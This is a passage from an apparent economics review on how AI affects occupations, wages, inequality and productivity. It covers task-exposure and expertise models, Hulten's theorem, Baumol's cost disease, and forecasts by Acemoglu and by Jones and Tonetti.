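| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Business and financial occupations lost nearly 10 percent from average exposure, but they recovered most of it because their exposure was concentrated and their employers were growing. Food preparation workers had little exposure to AI but still lost ground, because their employers rarely used AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

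The same pattern appears across pay levels. The highest-paid occupations lost about 7 percent of their employment share through average exposure to AI, but gained about 3 percent on net. For the middle 60 percent of the pay distribution, the net effect was close to zero. AI still accounts for about 14 to 16 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations.

These estimates compare occupations with one another, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. They also leave out computer and mathematical occupations, because many of these workers build or maintain the AI systems.

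The data end in 2023, about a year after generative AI became widely available, so they mostly cover older uses of AI such as sales forecasting, fraud detection and product recommendations. Hampole and colleagues expect generative AI to work through the same mechanisms but affect different tasks. The large gain for legal occupations, for example, depends on their low exposure to the earlier systems and may not last now that AI can draft and summarise documents.

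### The same measures over a century of patents

Schmidt and colleagues compare patents with occupational tasks to measure average exposure and concentration, then link both measures to employment in the American census between 1850 and 2020. Inventors may focus on work for which labour is scarce, so the researchers also predict patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For example, advances in information storage led to new computing technology in the 1980s and 1990s.

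A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its employment growth by 11 to 13 percentage points over a decade, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by 6 to 7 points. Neither effect is clear between 1880 and 1920, when the census was also changing how it defined occupations.

Exposure of manual tasks was followed by lower employment in both 1910–1970 and 1960–2020, while exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect in either period. For cognitive tasks, the effect changed from positive to negative as computers spread. In the model, this means ω for cognitive work was probably below χ at first and above it later. For example, a calculating machine could help an accountant prepare financial statements, but later software could do more of the preparation itself.

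The decline came partly from workers leaving exposed occupations, not only from young people choosing other careers. Over a decade, one standard deviation more average exposure reduced employment by about 2 percent among people who began the decade aged 16 to 25, 7 percent among those aged 26 to 45 and 11 percent among those aged 46 to 65. In the equation that also includes concentration, its benefit was about twice as large for the youngest group as for the other two, as one would expect if younger people find it easier to take on different tasks.

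In a comment published with the paper, the economist Christina Patterson offers another explanation for the effect of concentration. The study counts every task in an occupation equally and takes its task lists from a language model. When Patterson asked a model about telephone operators in the 1920s, it listed twelve tasks, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers, most of which were parts of one core task, connecting calls. Automatic exchanges took over that core task, but the study's method would probably count this as exposure spread over many tasks. Exposure to a machine that affected only a minor part of the job would look more concentrated. Employment may therefore have held up better in jobs with concentrated exposure because their core task survived, whether or not workers shifted their time between tasks.

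In the discussion of the paper, Schmidt and colleagues replied that the results were similar in the study of AI, which weights tasks by importance. However, those weights come from ratings between 1 and 5. If one task in a twelve-task job had the highest rating and all the others had the lowest, it would still get less than a third of the total weight, while the estimate from the model Patterson consulted was that connecting calls made up about 80 percent of an operator's job. The effect of concentration over the century also becomes much smaller and less precise once the researchers control for how much of each occupation's work was manual or cognitive. The job postings are therefore better evidence that effort moves between tasks than the link between concentration and employment is.

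### A forecast for AI

Schmidt and colleagues also use the model to forecast how AI will change relative demand for occupations over the next decade. They assume that AI can fully substitute for labour in cognitive tasks that need less than a year of training, is half as applicable to those that need one to five years, and cannot do those that need more. By this measure, about a third of all tasks are exposed to AI. They also assume that AI becomes about 14 percent cheaper each year, as computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015.

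Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated fifth of occupations falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated fifth, or about 6 percent over the decade. Relative to demand for production, transport and construction workers, demand falls by 0.59 percent a year for managers, 0.29 percent for sales workers and professionals, and 0.85 percent for clerical workers and technicians. Relative demand also falls for occupations that employ more women, largely because many women work in clerical and administrative jobs. The shift away from educated occupations would partly reverse the pattern of 1910 to 2020, when technology raised demand for the most educated occupations by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated.

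The direction of the forecast follows largely from the assumption that AI substitutes for people in cognitive work. The researchers set χ at 1.34 and estimate ω at 4.63 from the historical data, so occupations with more exposed tasks tend to lose employment. When they replace their own assumptions about which tasks are exposed with a published measure of exposure to generative AI, the relative decline for the most educated occupations nearly doubles, to 1.21 percent a year. If AI can also do cognitive tasks that need more than five years of training, the decline would probably be larger than in the main forecast.

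Cheaper products barely change these results. In the main forecast, the elasticity between industries' products is also 1.34, so lower costs in an industry do not raise its demand for labour in occupations that AI does not affect. Raising the elasticity to 1.72 has little effect on the forecast, because 1.72 is still far below 4.63.

The model leaves out new tasks and any change in the expertise that people's remaining tasks require. It also includes AI only as software for cognitive work. In another published comment, the economist William Kerr points out that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots and vehicles. If they succeed, the manual occupations that gain in the forecast could become exposed too.

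## Whether the tasks that change are the expert ones

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on how much training the lost tasks required compared with the remaining ones. If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people can do what remains, but if they take over the easiest, workers spend more of their time on tasks that few other people can do. A count of the tasks that machines take over leaves out how difficult those tasks were.

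The main examples are accounting clerks and stock clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. For accounting clerks, this work included recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, which was simpler than the problem-solving that remained. For stock clerks, it included compiling inventories and computing prices, which were the demanding part of the job. Most of what remained was counting, weighing and stocking goods.

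| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 31 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent, whereas the number of stock clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13 percent. A measure of exposure to routine automation would have predicted similar outcomes for both occupations.

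### A job as a bundle of tasks

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, firms assign each task separately to the cheapest worker or machine. Autor and Thompson instead assume that a worker must do all of a job's non-automated tasks, which they call bundling. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

The model ranks workers and tasks on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. Workers can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. Every job also includes generic tasks that anyone can do. Machines take over the expert tasks in order, starting with the easiest.

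Suppose a job includes expert tasks up to level 0.6 and machines can do those up to 0.4. Machines then do two-thirds of the job's expert tasks, but a worker still needs expertise of 0.6 to get the job. Once machines reach 0.6, only the generic tasks remain and anyone can do the job.

To see what happens to pay, let a be the percentage rise in output per worker, l the percentage rise in the number of workers, and χ the elasticity of substitution between occupations. The occupation's output grows by a + l percent, so its price has to fall by (a + l)/χ percent for buyers to take the extra output. Leaving aside the cost of the machines and any growth in the whole economy, the wage changes by

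a − (a + l)/χ = [(χ − 1) × a − l] / χ percent.

Suppose that χ is 2 and machines raise output per worker by 10 percent in two occupations. In the first, machines take over simple tasks, so nobody new qualifies and pay rises by 5 percent. In the second, they take over the last expert tasks, so anyone can do the job. If other jobs open to anyone pay 5 percent less than this occupation used to, people move into it from those jobs until its pay has fallen by 5 percent. By the formula, the number of workers in it rises by 20 percent.

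Pay and employment therefore move in opposite directions in one occupation relative to the other. But employment in the first occupation has not fallen, because the people who qualified before still qualify. The number of qualified people would shrink only if the job gained harder tasks. The model does not include new tasks, but Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to them.

The result also depends on their assumption that χ is above 1. If χ were 0.5, pay in the first occupation would fall by 10 percent even though nobody entered it, for the same reason the washers lost out in the laundry.

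### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions for 303 American occupations in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET. They measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each task's description, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of the task. Specialists tend to have their own words for things they discuss often, so a word counts as expert if it is rare in general reading and mostly confined to one subject. "Elasticity" counts because it appears mainly in economics, while "pernicious" is rare but is used in many subjects.

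The measure is clearly wrong about some tasks. Mopping scores as more expert than it should because "mop" is an uncommon word, while a physicist's task of devising tests for materials scores low because its description uses ordinary words. But the scores predict pay. In 2018, an occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 31 log points more (for small differences, a log point is close to 1 percent). The gap was about 12 log points between occupations of the same broad type whose workers had similar education.

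Autor and Thompson then used a language model to match tasks from the two years that had similar meanings, even where the wording had changed. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of keypunching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computers.

If an occupation's four tasks score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their average is 3. Losing the task that scores 6 lowers the average to 2, while losing the one that scores 1 raises it to about 3.7. The occupation loses a quarter of its tasks either way. In the model, however, entry depends on the hardest remaining task, so losing the easiest one would not change who qualifies. The data are therefore a better test of the general idea than of the exact model.

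### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

The table shows how changes in expertise and in the number of tasks were associated with wages and employment between 1980 and 2018. Each estimate holds the other change constant and compares occupations of the same broad type.

| Change in the occupation | Wages (log points) | Employment (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 | −5.1 |
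| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3 | +14.3 |

When an occupation gains tasks, its pay and employment both rise, as they would if demand for the occupation increased. When the occupation comes to require more expertise, pay also rises but employment falls, as would happen if the supply of workers shrank. The two kinds of change are almost unrelated across occupations, so counting lost tasks would miss the effect of changes in expertise.

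On their own, changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also cannot tell how much of the wage change came from changes in the same people's pay. If less expert workers enter an occupation, its average pay falls even if nobody already there takes a pay cut.

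These comparisons do not show what caused the tasks to change. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks and nothing else. Wages rose relative to other occupations where the calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss. This helps explain why automating routine work reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently lowering their pay.

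This test's results for employment are weaker. Predicted gains in expertise have no clear relationship with employment until Autor and Thompson drop four occupations that almost disappeared, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Their reason is that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, but these are also the occupations where automation affected employment most.

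Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks. Computers may have made clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them to meet all the demand for their work. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand is elastic. Rising pay is some evidence against this explanation, because fully met demand would normally push pay down. However, average pay could still have risen if the least expert clerks left.

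### Tasks that become easier

Autor and Thompson consider tasks that enter or leave a job. A technology can also make a task easier while people still do it. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification and distinguish it from automation and augmentation. Simplification lowers the skill a task requires, which helps less skilled workers most, while augmentation raises everyone's productivity at the task by the same proportion.

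Their model has five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), each rated from 1 to 7. If a worker's skill falls short of a task's requirement by g levels, productivity is multiplied by

exp(−0.044 × g²).

A shortfall of one level therefore reduces productivity by about 4 percent, and a shortfall of two levels by about 16 percent. If AI lowers the verbal skill a task requires from 5 to 4, a worker with a skill of 3 becomes about 14 percent more productive, while a worker with a skill of 5 gains nothing. An underqualified person can still do the job in this model, only less well, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model that person cannot do it at all.

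Workers also learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level. Simplification makes them more productive today but gives them less to learn from.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, recording their test scores when young and their later jobs and wages. They chose the values that made the observed wages and job choices most likely. For example, if people whose skills fell short of their job's requirements earned less than others in the same job, the size of that gap helped determine the figure of 0.044.

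The estimated model reproduces the spread of wages fairly well but is less good at predicting which occupations people switch to. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 for 22 broad groups of occupations but 0.20 for detailed ones, so the model's forecasts for particular occupations deserve less confidence than those for the whole wage distribution.

### Three scenarios for AI

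Althoff and Reichardt apply the model to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI cuts the time tasks take by an average of 25 percent and can do 22 percent of tasks alone. It most often lowers a task's skill requirement by one level.

In this scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 wage ratio, which compares a worker near the top of the wage distribution with one near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario and 33 percent in the rapid one.

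Augmentation raises average wages by about 22 percent and automation by about 8 percent. Simplification lowers them by about 3 percent, because people end up with fewer skills. But inequality falls because of simplification, and would rise slightly without it.

Many occupations follow the pattern of the stock clerks. Architecture, engineering and science occupations have the largest gains in employment share and the largest falls in average pay. By contrast, AI can do all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, so their employment falls sharply, but simplification plays little part and their relative pay hardly changes.

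These results assume that everyone adopts AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt also estimate how large adoption costs would have to be to explain why some workers use AI more than others in the same occupation. The estimates range from 22 percent of a worker's output for those who learn most easily to 28 percent for those who learn least easily.

| Moderate scenario | 90–10 wage ratio | Average wage |
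|---|---|---|
| No adoption costs | −24% | +28% |
| With adoption costs | −15% | +0.3% |

With these costs, almost all of the average wage gain disappears, although most of the fall in inequality remains. The 0.3 percent figure is probably too low for the long run, since it combines adoption costs estimated from 2024 surveys with the capabilities of a more advanced technology, and those costs should fall as firms learn how to use AI.

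### How much depends on AI ratings

Nobody has measured how AI changes the skill requirements of nearly 20,000 tasks, so Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate them.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Tasks in each occupation and their importance | O*NET |
| Workers' skills, jobs and wages | Survey and test scores |
| Skill each task requires without AI | AI ratings |
| Skill each task requires with AI | AI ratings |
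| Time that AI saves | AI ratings |
| Tasks that AI can do alone | AI ratings |
| Cost saving from automating a task (27 percent) | Acemoglu's estimate from experiments |

The ratings of skill requirements without AI agree well with other sources. When Althoff and Reichardt average them by occupation, the ratings have a correlation of between 0.79 and 0.93 with O*NET's scores. For tasks done by economists, the correlation with the average rating of two human experts is 0.70.

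The fall in inequality depends mainly on the ratings of how far AI lowers skill requirements, which are harder to check. The best evidence for these ratings comes from job advertisements. In occupations where the ratings predicted more simplification, the language of advertisements showed no unusual trend before 2022 but then became less specialised. By early 2026, each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations in the expertise index. This supports the direction of the ratings but cannot confirm that a typical task becomes one level easier. Employers may also have started using AI to write advertisements, which could change the wording even if the work stayed the same.

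The rise in average wages depends more on the ratings of time saved. Althoff and Reichardt calculate augmentation as the part of the productivity gain that simplification does not explain, so an error in the simplification ratings would also affect their estimate of augmentation.

### Easier entry against higher productivity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, reach a different conclusion about inequality. For each of 923 occupations, they measure the two forces in the wage formula above: the productivity gain, a, and the number of people who would newly qualify for the occupation, which determines how far l could rise. They also use language models to rate how much expertise tasks require with and without AI.

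Productivity gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise, which widens the wage gaps between occupations. Easier entry narrows those gaps, but not evenly. The number of newly qualified people is largest for occupations that require fairly high expertise and drops sharply for the most expert ones, where few people were close to qualifying. Pay therefore rises strongly in the most expert occupations, while competition limits pay growth in those just below. Pay also rises at the bottom, because some workers leave for better jobs. Productivity has the larger effect overall, so inequality between occupations increases.

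Althoff and Reichardt probably find the opposite for two reasons. They measure inequality between all workers, so they include the narrowing of pay gaps within each occupation. They also set the elasticity between occupations at 1.57. At that value, an extra productivity gain of 10 percent raises an occupation's relative pay by only about 3.6 percent if no workers enter it. At an elasticity of 4, the same gain would raise relative pay by 7.5 percent. A forecast of whether AI widens or narrows wage gaps therefore depends on how easily buyers can switch between occupations' products, as well as on what AI can do.

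In a second version of the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger include the time it takes to retrain. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law require similar expertise. In this version, easier entry alone reduces inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and about four-fifths of this effect occurs within nine years. Early wage data could therefore show the productivity gains before most of the new competition has arrived.

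Hosseini and Lichtinger also report some evidence from Klein Teeselink and Carey's (2026) analysis of job advertisements in 39 countries. After the release of ChatGPT, advertised wages rose for jobs where automation increased the expertise required, but not for jobs where automation reduced it. Autor and Thompson's model would predict this pattern, though the evidence does not show that pay fell in the jobs that came to require less expertise.

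### Workers with different strengths in the same job

A single scale of expertise cannot describe two people who are each better at a different part of the same job. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give every worker a separate skill for each task. When a machine takes over a task, workers spend the freed time on their other tasks in proportion to the time these already took. Apart from effects that are common to everyone in the job, a worker's log wage then changes by

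share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task),

with skills measured in logs and the remaining tasks weighted by time.

Suppose two administrators each spend 40 percent of the week keeping records and the rest dealing with customers, so they have the same exposure to AI. The first is 30 log points better at keeping records than at dealing with customers, and the reverse is true of the second. If software takes over the records, the first loses 12 log points of pay and the second gains 12.

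Freund and Mann group O*NET's tasks into 38 kinds and infer people's skills from their wages and job choices, using the same survey as Althoff and Reichardt. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage as an engineer gives some indication of how well they code, and comparing the two wages helps to show how well they write. The estimates also use AI ratings, since a language model generated the time diaries that determine how long workers in each occupation spend on each task.

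Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average and that high exposure lowers them. The largest gains and losses are among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of those who lose have no good alternative, because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would be likely to move to. People who move into a transformed job tend to gain. Some of them had avoided it because they were bad at the part that AI now does, as Freund and Mann explain in the August 2025 version of their paper.

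In Freund and Mann's model, low earners gain somewhat more than high earners, as in Althoff and Reichardt's, but for a different reason. Freund and Mann do not include simplification, and wage gaps narrow in their model because AI takes over analytical work, at which high earners tend to be better. Althoff and Reichardt find that such changes in the mix of tasks have little effect on inequality. They measure five broad skills from test scores, while Freund and Mann infer many narrower skills, so a person in their model can more easily be good at one part of a job and bad at another.

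The two models also differ on social skills. The value of these skills rises in Freund and Mann's model, because people spend more time with customers and colleagues, but falls in Althoff and Reichardt's, because AI also makes tasks that require social skills easier.

### Whether novices or experts gain most

If AI mainly simplifies tasks, novices should gain more from it than experts. Althoff and Reichardt cite four studies in which less skilled workers did gain more. The two most recent are *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) and a randomised experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2026) on productivity gaps between people with different levels of education. The studies cover several occupations, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to one job. But Althoff and Reichardt chose them to justify including simplification in their model, so the studies cannot show how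 often experts gain more.

Experts could gain more if AI takes over the simple parts of their work and leaves them the parts that few others can do. Autor and Thompson cite theoretical work by Ide and Talamàs in which AI can raise the pay of more knowledgeable workers and reduce that of less knowledgeable ones. Althoff and Reichardt cite the same economists for the opposite case, in which AI cannot work alone but helps less skilled people solve difficult problems. The results differ partly because AI replaces novices in the first case and assists them in the second.

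Novices can also gain the most within each occupation even when expert occupations gain more than others. Suppose that AI makes new lawyers 30 percent more productive and experienced lawyers 15 percent, but new cleaners only 2 percent and experienced cleaners 1 percent. The productivity gap between new and experienced workers narrows in both occupations, while the gap between lawyers and cleaners widens. An experiment on lawyers alone would miss the widening gap between occupations.

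Novices can gain a lot on one task and still be unable to enter the occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that AI could let paralegals do parts of document production that used to require a lawyer. But if that work is bundled with arguing in court, which a paralegal cannot do, the paralegal still cannot take the lawyer's job unless firms separate the two tasks.

The gains may also change with time. Althoff and Reichardt cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI slowed the learning of new skills. A novice who does better work with AI now may therefore take longer to become an expert, and an experiment lasting only a few hours would measure the better work but not the delay.

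## How gains in single tasks add up to economy-wide productivity

In the two-task example, doubling the efficiency of one task raised total output by 37 percent at σ = 0.5. To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, economists do the same calculation for thousands of tasks. The result depends on how many tasks improve, what share of total costs they account for, and how much the other tasks limit the overall gain.

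### Small gains and large gains

Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, covers small gains. In an efficient economy, a gain in one task raises TFP by

s × a,

where a is the efficiency gain and s is the task's share of total costs. If drafting accounts for 5 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent more efficient, TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. Hulten stated the theorem for industries, which buy from one another, so the weight in that case is an industry's sales divided by GDP.

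The formula does not contain σ, even though σ determines whether hours move into or out of drafting. In an efficient economy, the last hour adds the same value in every task, so moving a few hours hardly changes total output. The theorem can fail where this condition does not hold, as in the call centre whose agents earned more than they could elsewhere.

A large gain also changes the task's share of costs. According to the elasticity condition, the share changes by about (σ − 1) × s × (1 − s) × a. Because the share moves gradually from its old value to its new one, about half of this change applies on average over the course of the improvement. TFP therefore rises by approximately

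s × a + ½ × (σ − 1) × s × (1 − s) × a²,

with gains measured in logs. When efficiency doubles in half of all tasks, a is 0.69 and the first term alone gives a rise of 41 percent. At σ = 0.5, the second term reduces this to 37 percent.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, generalise this correction to economies with many industries and different elasticities. Their second-order term also depends on how much an industry's share changes when its productivity changes. Because a² is positive whether efficiency rises or falls, complementarity reduces gains and increases losses. Halving efficiency in half of all tasks would reduce output by 31 percent at σ = 0.5, compared with 29 percent if shares stayed constant.

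Even the corrected formula becomes inaccurate for very large gains, so the table uses the exact production function. It shows total output as a multiple of its starting level, assuming that labour can move between tasks.

| Efficiency gain in half of all tasks | Shares stay constant (σ = 1) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
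| Unlimited | No limit | 4 | 2.7 |

At σ = 0.5, an unlimited gain in half of all tasks only quadruples output. Workers who are no longer needed in the improved tasks move to the other tasks and double the amount done there. If they could not move, output would only double.

### Baumol's cost disease

The same arithmetic applies when one task improves a little every year. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it ever did. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people go on buying both, a growing share of their spending goes to the goods and services whose productivity grows most slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

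In the earlier example, one of two equal tasks improved by 3 percent a year, and its share of labour fell to a third in about 47 years at σ = 0.5. Over that time, total output growth slows from 1.5 to 1 percent a year. After a century, growth is just over half a percent a year and output is 2.7 times its starting level, compared with about 4.5 times if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent. If σ were 2, the improving task's share would rise and growth would approach 3 percent.

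Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give computers as an example. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of American business income that pays for information technology rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3 percent. One would expect this if the tasks computers do and other tasks are complements. The share doesn't measure σ directly, though, because it also depends on how many new tasks computers take over.

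### Acemoglu's forecast from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to forecast how much AI would raise American TFP over ten years.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | About 20% |
| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% |
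| Saving in the task's total cost | About 15% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years (4.6% × 15%) | About 0.7% |

The forecast comes to less than 0.1 percent a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent figure covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for smaller savings on harder tasks, the forecast ten-year gain fell to just over 0.5 percent.

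The forecast is low because Acemoglu expected AI to affect fewer than one task in twenty within ten years. It also leaves out new tasks and any acceleration of scientific research. Weak links have almost no effect on the result, since the second-order correction at σ = 0.5 would lower the forecast by only about 0.03 percentage points.

In a reply the same year, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

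Later evidence has changed the estimated share of tasks more than the other inputs. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay to adapt a system to each task. A general-purpose language model can do many tasks without that expense. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, AI can do 22 percent of tasks on its own. If those tasks have average costs and the saving is still 15 percent, TFP would rise by 3.3 percent, nearly five times Acemoglu's figure. This calculation relies on language models' ratings of what AI could do, and firms may take longer than ten years to make use of that capability.

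The assumption that AI saves much less on hard tasks also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam.

The case for changing the average cost saving is weaker, and Althoff and Reichardt still used 27 percent in 2026. The average time saving of 1.9 percent in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* is much smaller because it includes activities that AI barely affects. If that saving applied to all paid work, it would raise TFP by about 1 percent, which is more than Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade.

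### Automation as a switch to faster-improving producers

Acemoglu's calculation treats automation as a one-time saving. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the benefit comes later, because machines keep improving after they take over a task.

Suppose a worker does a task for $10 and a machine's cost has just fallen to $10. Switching to the machine at that point saves nothing. But if the machine becomes 3.6 percent cheaper every year and the worker's cost stays the same, the machine will do the task for less than $5 twenty years later. In their model, TFP growth is

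other growth + people's improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

"Improvement" means the annual growth in how productively people or machines do the tasks assigned to them.

TFP in American private business grew 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. To find out how much of this came from machines, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. The automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

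When people have fewer tasks to do, they can put more hours into each one. With σ at 0.3, this would have raised the overall productivity of labour by 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. In the data it rose only 2.3 percent, so people's improvement and other growth together contributed roughly nothing. Machines must therefore account for nearly all TFP growth. Since capital received about 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

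Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but never taken over another task after 1950. Baumol's disease would have eliminated at least 87 percent of TFP growth. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. The calculation also bears on how growth and capital's share could have stayed so steady during decades of automation, a question that Aghion, Jones and Jones raised in 2019. Cheaper machines reduce capital's share, but moving more tasks to machines raises it again.

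The weakest part of this history is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this by arguing that work people find difficult, such as complex mathematics, is often easy for machines.

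### The simulated future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecast. Part of total output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks, including tasks in research itself, which raises output and pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth, but the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, slow it down. For example, when a software team writes code far faster but releases only slightly more software, a weak link is limiting its output.

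In their January 2026 draft, which set the elasticity σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti found that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than if growth stayed at its initial rate. The March revision sets σ at 0.3 and finds a gain of 13 percent by 2060. Comparing the drafts does not isolate the effect of the elasticity, because a lower σ also changes the rate of machine improvement inferred from historical data, and the initial growth rate differs between the drafts.

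Whether growth eventually accelerates without limit depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

[people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output.

If the result is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate, at least when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, the result is about 1.3 at σ = 0.5, just under 1 at σ = 0.3 and about 0.9 at σ = 0.2. The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely, but the difference takes many decades to appear.

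Two other assumptions matter more for the near future. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti also tried a one-time rise of 25 percent in research productivity, which put output after twenty years 22 percent above the initial trend instead of 4 percent. In March, they added a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In that case, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

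### What a limitless supply of some tasks would be worth

A simpler calculation shows the effect of σ more directly. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while the inputs to every other task stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the initial share of those tasks in GDP. They put the share of software at 2 percent and that of cognitive work at a third. The last column of the table adds the gain if the people and equipment that AI replaces could move to the remaining tasks and be just as useful there.

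| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work, with freed inputs moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +66% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |

For σ up to 0.5, the gain depends more on whether displaced workers can find equally useful work than on the exact elasticity. An office worker is unlikely to become an equally good electrician, so the actual gain would probably lie between the last two columns.

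More recent work by Jones seems to use an even lower elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his calculation that GDP rises by 19 percent if AI replaces half of all inputs. By the formula above, this implies a σ of 0.2. The blog Bayesian Investor gives the same value in its discussion of Jones and Tonetti's model.

### Whether past elasticities still apply

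Nobody has measured σ for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, including a mean of 0.3 from a review of many studies and values of 0.4 to 0.7 from more recent ones. Like estimates of the elasticity between two groups of workers, these include the effect of reassigning tasks, so σ should be lower than they are.

That argument supports a low σ for the technologies of the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI may change numbers the model treats as fixed. For example, AI might make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier results, so that the same research spending produces more ideas. Bayesian Investor adds that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

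The case based on the computer industry is a partial answer because machines improve much faster in it than they have in the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti regard their slow and fast cases as extremes and expect the future to combine elements of both. But both cases set σ at 0.3. The historical estimates come from price changes far smaller than those in the table, so they cannot show how firms would respond if a third of their work became almost free.

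### Working around a bottleneck

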